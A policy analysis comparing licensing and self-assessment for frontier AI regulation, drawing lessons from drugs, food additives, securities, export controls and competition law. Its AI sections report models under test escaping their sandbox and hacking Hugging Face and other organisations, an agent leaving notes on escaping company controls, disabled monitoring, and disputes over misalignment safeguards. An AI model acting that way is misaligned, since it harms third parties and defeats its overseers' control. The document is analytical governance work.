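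The Commission reviewed the new regime in 2009 and reported that the change had gone smoothly. It evaluated the regulation again in 2024 and found that it had broadly achieved its aims. Both times it was assessing its own reform and relied heavily on what companies, lawyers and national authorities told it. Neither review counted agreements that companies had abandoned out of caution, so while the reviews are good evidence that self-assessment was workable, they are weak evidence that it reduced over-compliance.

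Some caution clearly remained, especially over unfamiliar kinds of cooperation. In a 2020 survey by the law firm Linklaters, more than half of the sustainability managers questioned knew of joint environmental projects that companies had dropped because of the legal risk. Respondents may want looser rules, and Linklaters sells advice on the subject. But the pattern is plausible, because companies had few decided cases to guide them in weighing an environmental benefit against a higher price.

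European companies also began assessing their own compliance only after four decades of decisions, judgments and block exemptions had shown them what the law allowed. Frontier developers have nothing comparable to rely on, because few cases have been decided yet. The European experience supports moving from review to self-assessment once officials have learned which cases are harmless, so it is a poor guide to regulating frontier AI at this stage.

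### Remedies that reduce the loss

A safe harbour is a set of definite conditions under which a firm cannot be liable. It removes the uncertainty that, in Calfee and Craswell's model, can make firms too careful. The clearest evidence that safe harbours work comes from company forecasts. American companies used to avoid predicting their earnings because shareholders might sue if a prediction turned out wrong. In 1995 Congress protected forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings.

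Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied 523 technology and pharmaceutical companies before and after the change. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, they found that more companies issued forecasts and that companies issued more of them. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of a lawsuit, so the booming stock market of the time is less likely to be the whole explanation. Companies had abandoned a lawful activity, and they resumed it once the law described it clearly.

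For AI, a legislature could protect a developer that ran specified tests and found no sign of danger. This protection would be only as good as the tests, and it would suit common, reversible harms much better than catastrophes, for which passing a list of known tests may mean little.

No-action letters have a weaker record. SEC staff issued the first one for a token sale in April 2019, to TurnKey Jet, which wanted to sell tokens for private flights. Each token would always cost one dollar, customers could use it at once, and the company would not use the proceeds to build its platform. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, objected that this was so clearly not a sale of securities that the letter might make people think the law covered more than it did. Only a handful of token projects received letters in the following years. Staff are most willing to issue letters when a firm's plans are clearly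 lawful, and refusing to answer can frighten firms whose plans are less clear-cut.

European officials were even more reluctant to give advance rulings. When the Commission ended notification in 2004, it offered companies informal guidance letters on new questions. It issued the first ones 21 years later, in July 2025, after loosening the conditions for issuing them. An offer of advance rulings can therefore be almost useless to firms unless the law gives them a right to an answer by a deadline.

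The Fable 5 order also shows that guidance does not reassure a careful firm if officials can suddenly abandon it. BIS had published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that led cloud companies to believe remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions were still on the agency's website when the department took the opposite view in its letter to Anthropic.

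Under EU customs law, an importer can ask a member state how a product should be classified, and the answer normally binds both the importer and customs authorities throughout the EU for three years. A developer could benefit from a similar ruling on whether a control covers its model, but three years would be far too long for a product that changes every few months. A ruling tied to a particular version and its test results, with an exception for serious new evidence, would be more suitable.

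Another remedy, suggested by Mayer Brown, is to publish the technical characteristics that make a model a concern. BIS could do this through the temporary category on its control list for newly controlled items. Developers could then measure their models before launch and build a way to separate permitted users from forbidden ones, which Anthropic had no time to do on 12 June. An official who discovers an unexpected danger would still need to act faster than a published rule allows. In that case, an order will do less damage to lawful use if it cuts off only the customers or functions it names.

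## Which regime firms evade more

Like over-compliance, evasion is hard to measure, because firms rarely announce it. Every count is therefore a count of what somebody noticed, and officials notice more where they look harder. Firms have four main ways to evade a rule:

- Open breach. The firm does in public what the rule forbids, and takes its chances with the penalty.
- Concealment. The firm breaks the rule and hides the facts that would show it.
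- Redesign. The firm changes its product or its structure so that the wording of the rule no longer covers it, although much of the danger remains.
- Self-serving reading. The firm settles a doubtful coverage question in its own favour and acts on the answer.

Open breach and concealment are illegal, but redesigning to avoid a rule usually is not, and a self-serving interpretation of a rule may turn out to be correct. Most public disputes about frontier AI concern interpretation, because developers still decide for themselves in nearly every case whether a rule applies to them.

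### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, states that OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models rated that way. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

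OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the safeguards for each rating. For a High rating in cybersecurity, these include safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. Misalignment here means that a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. The group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks.

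OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. It had already argued this in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that proxy tests and internal experts' judgment showed no such autonomy, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

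The framework gives this reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the cybersecurity entry, but in the description of the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could get past its monitoring. A separate table on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with that ability also has a High rating in any category. OpenAI can argue that the two passages express one rule. But the safeguard in the cybersecurity entry would then add almost nothing to the separate table, and lawyers usually avoid readings that make a provision redundant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous.

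OpenAI's treatment of the evidence is harder to defend than its reading of the text. It assumed the worst about hacking because it could not rule the ability out. It acknowledged having no "robust evaluations" of autonomy, yet it concluded from proxy tests that the model fell short. Elsewhere in the system card, it described the hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". If OpenAI had applied the same caution to both abilities, the safeguards might well have been necessary on either reading of the text. It apparently did not have those safeguards. It had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it said this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use.

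California's Attorney General would have to settle the dispute, and the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials accepted OpenAI's reading, rejected it or never looked at it. A licensing authority would have had to rule on the release before launch. But the disputed safeguard concerns use inside the company, which begins before release, so a licence that covered only the release might have left the dispute unresolved.

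### Promises that are hard to break

Developers can also avoid violations by promising little, and OpenAI's framework may already do so. Before SB 53 took effect, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues had concluded that the framework does not guarantee any mitigation of AI risk (*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, 2025). Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject.

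A developer may also write a second document for the regulator. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic published a separate, thinner compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. In February 2026 it removed from that policy its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher describes the work of the Midas Project, which campaigns on the issue, but the existence of both documents is public record. OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the law's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Having two documents makes it harder to tell which promises the law enforces.

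Google's dispute with the Midas Project was about what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, the company first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later said that it had done additional evaluations. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that new model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

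Developers can interpret their rules generously even when acting in good faith. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. The same pressure exists in every company that would lose months of sales by concluding that its systems have those capabilities. It would also exist under licensing wherever developers decide for themselves whether they need to apply for a license.

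### Agents that left the test environment

The incidents of July 2026 raised different coverage questions, because the models did the damage before any release. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the test environment to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

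Jonathan Snow, an official at the California office that receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" at which state law would have required OpenAI to report it, according to the local news site Mission Local. Legislators had deliberately set the threshold that way. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill restricted some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. LawAI was less certain than Snow, calling it "far from clear" whether the breach met the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws, of which only California's was in force.

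OpenAI's failure to tell the state about the breach was therefore probably not evasion, and the company did disclose it to the public. The gap still matters, because a developer could lawfully have told no one. When KQED reported, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, and outsiders could not tell whether other developers had had any.

In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen state attorneys general, none from the three states with frontier AI laws, told OpenAI that it might have violated older consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it had the tests under control. But developers use such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a long halt would make dangerous models harder to identify.

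In Europe the dispute is about the exemption for research. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and only providers whose models are already on the market must report serious incidents. The European Commission tells the public that research and development before release "are not subject to this regulation". If Küsters is right, the Act does not cover the stage at which developers run their most dangerous tests.

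The Commission has two possible answers. First, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already on the market, so its developer had duties towards it whatever the status of the unreleased model. Second, the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that may arise from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release. It is also unclear where testing ends, because a company that lets hundreds of employees use a model for ordinary work has arguably put it into service, even if it still calls the model experimental.

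The AI Office has begun to test these arguments. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

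The July incidents also weakened OpenAI's position from February. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly worked for days without human direction, which looks very much like long-range autonomy. So the misalignment safeguards should have applied even on OpenAI's own reading. Several experts told Nolan (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, 2026) that the models seemed to have reached the framework's top level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. That level requires exploits "of all severity levels", which again leaves room for argument. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached it, but promised a technical report.

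### Tokens sold without registration

Securities law provides the largest recent example of open breach. Companies raised more than $5 billion by selling digital tokens in 2017, and still more in 2018. The SEC had warned in a July 2017 report on a project called The DAO that tokens could be securities. That December its chairman, Jay Clayton, said that nobody had registered a token sale. Two months later he told senators, "I believe every ICO [initial coin offering] I've seen is a security."

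Not all of these sellers broke the law, since some used Regulation D and sold only to accredited investors, others excluded Americans, and some had reasonable arguments that their tokens were not securities under the Howey test. But a great many sold to the American public without registering or qualifying for an exemption, and the penalties came late. In November 2018 the SEC imposed its first fines solely for failing to register a token sale. Airfox and Paragon each paid $250,000 and agreed to offer refunds. Block.one, which had raised about $4 billion, paid $24 million in 2019, or 0.6% of the proceeds, which is too little to have deterred a company that foresaw the fine.

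Telegram, the messaging company, did much worse because the SEC sued before Telegram had delivered its tokens. It had raised $1.7 billion under Regulation D, but in March 2020 a court found that the first buyers were likely to resell to the public and blocked the delivery. Telegram returned more than $1.2 billion to investors. The difference between the two cases suggests that the power to stop a sale deterred more than the fines did, even though both companies had decided for themselves that they could proceed.

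Some firms also fail to file the short notice they owe the SEC after a private sale. The SEC's economists checked the notices against other records of investment funds and brokers' offerings, and estimated that as many as 10% of eligible offerings had no notice. A company that doesn't file normally keeps its exemption, so it risks little. In December 2024 the SEC fined two companies and an investment adviser for late notices, and the largest penalty was $195,000.

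### Food ingredients the FDA never saw

Because companies can make GRAS decisions without telling the FDA, most of the evidence about them comes from outside groups. Researchers at the Pew Charitable Trusts, led by Thomas Neltner, estimated in 2011 that companies had made about 1,000 such undisclosed decisions. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, searched company websites and trade publications and found 275 ingredients, from 56 companies, that appeared to be on sale on the basis of such undisclosed decisions. Both groups want stricter rules, and the gap between their figures mostly reflects how little is known about these decisions.

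The exemption has almost replaced the approval procedure. The Environmental Working Group, another campaigning organisation, counted 766 new food chemicals between 2000 and 2021, and found that companies had asked for approval as an additive for only ten. The count includes ingredients that companies disclosed voluntarily, so it measures how rarely companies choose approval when they can avoid it, but is weak evidence about concealment.

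A company can lawfully decide, without telling the FDA, that an ingredient is exempt from approval, if the ingredient really is generally recognized as safe. In 2022 Daily Harvest sold a lentil dish containing tara flour, a protein from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA received 393 reports of illness, 133 of them involving hospitalization. It had never evaluated the flour, and it concluded only in 2024 that the flour did not qualify for the exemption and had needed approval. No one had to conceal anything in the meantime, because the law did not require companies to report such decisions.

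Companies that notify the FDA can withdraw the notice when officials raise doubts, and may still sell the ingredient. The FDA's proposed rule would make notice compulsory. Officials could then, without first proving that an ingredient was unsafe, penalise a company for failing to send a notice, although they would still have to find the company.

### Chips below the line, smuggled and rented

Export controls on AI chips require a licence above a technical threshold, and firms can avoid the requirement by designing chips that fall just below it. The first broad rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia modified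 its next generation in the same way to make the H800, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023 to catch both chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which computed much more slowly but had fast memory, which is useful for running a trained model. In April 2025 BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, though the government let sales resume that summer. Each redesign was lawful, but whether it was evasion depends on what BIS had wanted to stop. If BIS wanted China to have slower chips, the H20 complied. The A800 is harder to excuse because it kept all its computing power. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around the line, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

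Smuggling is harder to measure. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published in 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from press reports, court records and sellers' advertisements. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in China that year. The lawfully redesigned chips therefore probably far outnumbered the smuggled ones, though each H20 had less computing power.

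Chinese companies could legally use restricted chips, without a redesign, by renting them in data centres abroad, because the rules controlled where a chip went. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives full of training data and built models there on about 300 rented servers. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule closed a gap that had been open for four years, but data centres must now decide whether the computing power they supply is "significant".

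### Whether licensing reduces evasion or moves it

Firms needed prior clearance for both chips and tokens, and they evaded the requirement on a large scale in both cases. Drug approval is evaded less. The FDA estimated in 2006 that unapproved medicines made up less than 2% of prescriptions in the United States, and many of those dated from before the modern rules. The difference is probably that pharmacies and insurers check for approval and mostly refuse to handle drugs without it, whereas token buyers in 2017 did not ask about registration and smugglers' customers wanted the chips because they were forbidden.

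Income tax shows the same effect within self-assessment. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans fail to report about 1% of wages, which employers report to the tax office and withhold tax from. For income that nobody else reports, such as much of what small businesses earn, the figure is about 55%. Both kinds of income are self-assessed, and people differ little in honesty according to where their money comes from, but officials have another source of information only for the wages.

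Drug companies that want to avoid approval use the exemptions from it. Dietary supplements do not need approval before sale, and Jenna Tucker and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2016 the FDA identified 776 supplements that contained undeclared drugs, mostly marketed for sexual enhancement, weight loss or muscle building. Pharmacies that mix medicines for individual patients are also exempt. One of them, the New England Compounding Center, supplied thousands of vials to clinics across the country as a manufacturer would, and in 2012 its contaminated injections killed at least 64 people. It had a pharmacy licence, and state and federal officials each had reason to think the other was responsible for overseeing it.

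For frontier AI, a licence would probably make open breach rare. Only a few companies can train such models, their releases are public, and cloud providers and business customers could check for a licence as pharmacies do. An official would also replace the developer as the judge of whether the model was safe enough, which would remove the kind of self-serving reading at issue in February. But developers would have more reason to argue that the rules don't cover them, because avoiding a licence would save months of waiting, while avoiding SB 53 saves a report and some legal risk.

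Developers would therefore have more incentive to answer in their own favor the questions still left to them: whether an updated model counts as a new one, whether a training run crosses the threshold, and whether heavy use by staff still counts as testing. The disputes of 2026 already concern two of these questions.

### Remedies

Under an anti-avoidance clause, courts judge a transaction by its effect rather than its form. Regulation D's clause denies the exemption to any offering that complies technically but is part of a scheme to evade registration. Under American tax law, if a transaction has no real purpose except to save tax, the taxpayer loses the benefit and also pays a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the return did not disclose the relevant facts. An AI statute could similarly treat several training runs, or several related companies, as one if the developer had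 split them to stay below a threshold. Such clauses are vague by design, so they add to the uncertainty that makes cautious firms give up lawful activity. The higher penalty for nondisclosure is the better part of the tax rule, because a firm can avoid it by disclosing the facts.

Requiring firms to notify officials when they decide they are exempt from a rule builds on the same idea. The EU's AI Act already requires this of providers that decide their systems are not high-risk. A similar rule for safety frameworks would require a developer to tell the regulator before launch whenever it concludes that a safeguard listed for a model's rating does not apply, and to explain why. OpenAI published such an explanation in its system card on the day of release, so giving notice earlier would have taken little extra work, and California's officials could have objected before the model was released.

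Firms can evade disclosure duties too. Since 2010 large American companies have had to list their uncertain tax positions for the Internal Revenue Service, but only those for which they have set money aside in their accounts or expect to go to court. In a 2017 study, Erin Towery found that after the rule took effect, companies set less money aside but claimed no fewer tax benefits. They had apparently changed their accounts to shorten the list. A duty to notify an exemption should therefore depend on facts the firm cannot adjust so easily, such as a score on a named test or the size of a training run.

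Audits help if the auditor has something definite to check. Gallagher notes that a developer with a thin compliance framework would probably pass, and rightly. Information from third parties may be more useful for determining which developers the rules cover. Cloud companies know roughly how much computing power each customer uses, so requiring them to report the largest training runs would help regulators check developers' own reports, as employers' wage reports help tax authorities check workers' returns. This would miss developers that own their data centres. EU officials can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, without having to prove that it broke any other rule, as a lawyer quoted by The Next Web explains.

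Employees are the best source on what happens inside a company. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 large corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where a whistleblower can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%. The attorneys general's letter to OpenAI suggests that staff might have had something to report before July, since it cites press accounts of earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, and of an agent that left notes on how to escape the company's controls.

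American protection for whistleblowers is uneven. California protects some employees of frontier developers, but its legislature removed contractors from the bill. Outside testers may be among the first to see a failure. Connecticut adopted protections for frontier-model whistleblowers in May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Protection from dismissal may also not be enough to persuade someone to report a company in which they hold shares worth millions. A reward modelled on the SEC's, which pays 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million, would offer almost nothing under California's SB 53, which caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million.

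## Which regime produces misleading safety evidence

Under either regime, most of the evidence about a frontier model's safety comes from its developer, but the developer's reasons to mislead differ. A licence applicant has to pass a test that it usually knows in advance, so it gains from anything that improves its score. A self-assessing firm may never have to pass a test, but it needs records that will look reasonable if an official or a court examines them later, and it can keep bad results out of those records by not running experiments that might go badly. For example, a developer that never ran such an experiment can claim SB 53's good-faith excuse for false statements more easily than one that ran it and ignored a bad result.

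In a small trial, chance can hide a real effect. This usually hurts a drug company, which has to show that its product has an effect, but it helps an AI developer, which has to show that its model does not help attackers. Suppose 10% of untrained volunteers can complete a weapons-planning task with a search engine, and 30% can complete it with the model. A trial with 20 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time, compared with about 95% of the time for a trial with 100 in each group. A developer that runs the smaller trial can therefore probably report, truthfully, that it found no significant effect. A licensing official can reject such a trial before it starts, whereas under self-assessment somebody has to notice the flaw after the release.

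### Drug trials

Statisticians summarise a drug trial with a p-value, which is the chance that a useless drug would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. *Big little lies*, a catalogue of dubious research practices, defines "p-hacking" broadly as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. For example, a company might measure ten outcomes and report only the best. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of passing on each outcome has a 22% chance of passing on at least one of ten independent outcomes.

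Head, Holman and colleagues searched the text of scientific papers by computer for *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (2015). They found that p-hacking was widespread, but its effect seemed weak compared with the real effects under study. Most of those scientists did not have to satisfy a regulator. In *P-hacking in Clinical Trials* (2020), Jérôme Adda, Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani studied companies that did, using 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 drug trials in the US government's public registry. If companies were manipulating the results of failed trials to make them statistically significant, an unusual number of p-values should have fallen just below the significance threshold.

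Adda and colleagues found no such pile-up across the whole sample, but a separate test found a jump at the 5% significance threshold in Phase III trials by smaller companies. Phase III trials, the large ones that usually decide approval, also had more significant results than Phase II trials. This could be due to manipulation, or to companies dropping drugs that do badly in Phase II. Adda and colleagues linked each drug's trials across phases and showed that dropping weak drugs explained almost all of the increase for large companies, but only part of it for small ones.

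The difference plausibly arises because a large company will need the regulator's trust for its next drug, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, while a small one may depend on a single product. The unexplained part does not prove cheating, and the study could not include results that companies never posted. Still, the study suggests that approval has not led to widespread p-hacking in the most important results, at least in a field where companies must register their trials and the regulator examines the data.

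Drug companies have misled doctors more than they have misled the FDA. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with their publication in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective. To anyone relying on the journals, 94% of the trials would have appeared successful, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The approval process gave the FDA a right to the whole record. When an AI developer chooses which tests to publish, outsiders see only what the developer selects, like the doctors who relied on journals.

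### Approval on indirect evidence

A company can also pass an honestly run test that measures the wrong thing. Clinical trials often use a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement such as tumour size that researchers expect to predict whether patients live longer or feel better. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often come before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

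Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, but it is already selling the drug and may lose the approval if the trial fails. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services counted 278 applications that had received accelerated approval. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Many of the other 69 were not yet due, so an unfinished trial is not by itself evidence of delay.

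Completed confirmatory trials have often failed to show that a drug helps patients. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Scheffer Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 cases, yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, sometimes based on another surrogate measure. A drug without such proof may still work, but removing one that doesn't can take a long time. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

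Nearly every test of catastrophic AI risk uses a surrogate measure, because testers cannot let volunteers build a weapon to see whether a model helps. Accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on surrogate measures, is therefore a closer guide to licensing AI than ordinary drug approval is. Its main lesson is that regulators should secure the follow-up study before the company starts earning money from the product. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

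The 510(k) procedure, which compares a medical device with an earlier one (its predicate), usually involves no clinical trial. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought posed a risk of serious harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 had been cleared through the 510(k) procedure and only 21 had been through full premarket approval. These figures are weak evidence of the risk per device, because far more devices take the 510(k) route. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison among 510(k) devices and found that those whose predicate had suffered the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to suffer one themselves as matched devices.

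When each product is cleared because it resembles an earlier one, the latest can also end up unlike the first. The FDA cleared a metal hip implant, DePuy's ASR XL, in 2008 without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it two years later because too many patients needed another operation. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg (2013) traced the chain of earlier devices behind that clearance through 95 devices over five decades and found none with the same combination of features. An AI regulator that cleared each model because it resembled the last one could make the same mistake, since many small increases in capability can add up to a dangerous one.

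### Chinese profits just above the line

From 1996 to 1998, a listed company in China could apply for permission to issue more shares only if its return on equity (profit as a share of owners' capital) was at least 10% in each of the previous three years. Kevin Chen and Hongqi Yuan (2004), in *Earnings Management and Capital Resource Allocation*, found a heavy concentration of companies just above 10%, whereas real business results would normally spread more smoothly. Many of the companies had reached 10% with income from outside their main business, such as asset sales.

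Chen and Yuan found that officials looked harder at companies with unusual amounts of such income, and improved with practice. But many of these companies still won approval, and they later performed worse than the other successful applicants. In 1999 the regulator lowered the yearly minimum return to 6%, while requiring a three-year average of 10%. Qiao Yu, Bin Du and Qian Sun (2006), in *Earnings Management at Rights Issues Thresholds*, found that reported returns then clustered just above 6%, which is hard to explain unless companies were aiming at the rule. Some companies may have reached the minimum by working harder, so the size of the cluster may overstate the amount of manipulation.

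China began to replace approval of new listings with "registration" in 2019, first on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies and by 2023 on all its main exchanges. The exchange questions a company about its disclosures, and the national regulator then registers the offering. This is still review before sale, much like the American system, but it relies less on past profit than approval did. STAR accepts loss-making companies that meet other conditions, such as a minimum expected market value.

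Registration changed what companies had reason to exaggerate. STAR's criteria included spending on research, so a company could gain by relabelling ordinary costs as research. Main-board companies, by contrast, still needed an average return on equity of 6% over three years to make certain public offerings of new shares. Early in 2021 the regulator chose 20 applicants for on-site inspection, and 16 withdrew. Some may have had innocent reasons, but the high proportion suggests that many applicants had counted on nobody checking. Two companies that joined STAR in 2020 later lost their listings for fraud in their applications. Because the criteria and the inspections changed together, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of registration from theirs.

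### Panels that food companies chose

The best evidence on self-assessment comes from food ingredients, and even there it covers only decisions that companies chose to show the FDA. Thomas Neltner and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe*, examined 451 voluntary notices from 1997 to 2012. They recorded who had decided that each ingredient was safe:

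- an employee of the manufacturer, in 22.4% of cases
- an employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer had chosen, in 13.3%
- a panel of experts that the manufacturer or its consultant had chosen, in 64.3%.

None of the decisions came from a panel selected by an independent body. One expert served on 128 of the 290 panels, and more than three-quarters of the panels included at least one of the ten busiest experts. Toxicology is a small field, which explains some of this repetition, but an expert who depends on repeat invitations has a reason to avoid a reputation for saying no.

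Neltner and colleagues measured conflicts of interest and did not show that any panel was wrong. The Natural Resources Defense Council calculated in 2014 that the FDA rejected, or companies withdrew, about one in five notices. Some of those ingredients may have been safe but poorly documented. Still, officials found enough to question in a sizeable minority of the decisions that companies chose to disclose, and no one can calculate the same rate for undisclosed decisions.

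### Anthropic's risk report

Frontier developers produce more elaborate self-assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. The company lists weaknesses in its case and had its model Claude review the assessment.

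METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on alignment training and safeguards. An argument from limited ability has to be made again for each more capable model. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

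The public version of the report left out examples that METR could read. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. As with the antidepressant trials, outsiders saw a more favourable picture than the reviewer did. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's check.

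METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. With much deeper access to the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A developer that applies its own threshold can therefore be right about the immediate danger and still be late to report that its models have crossed the threshold.

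Giving reviewers deeper access did not give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust the reviewers' judgment on questions where informed people could disagree.

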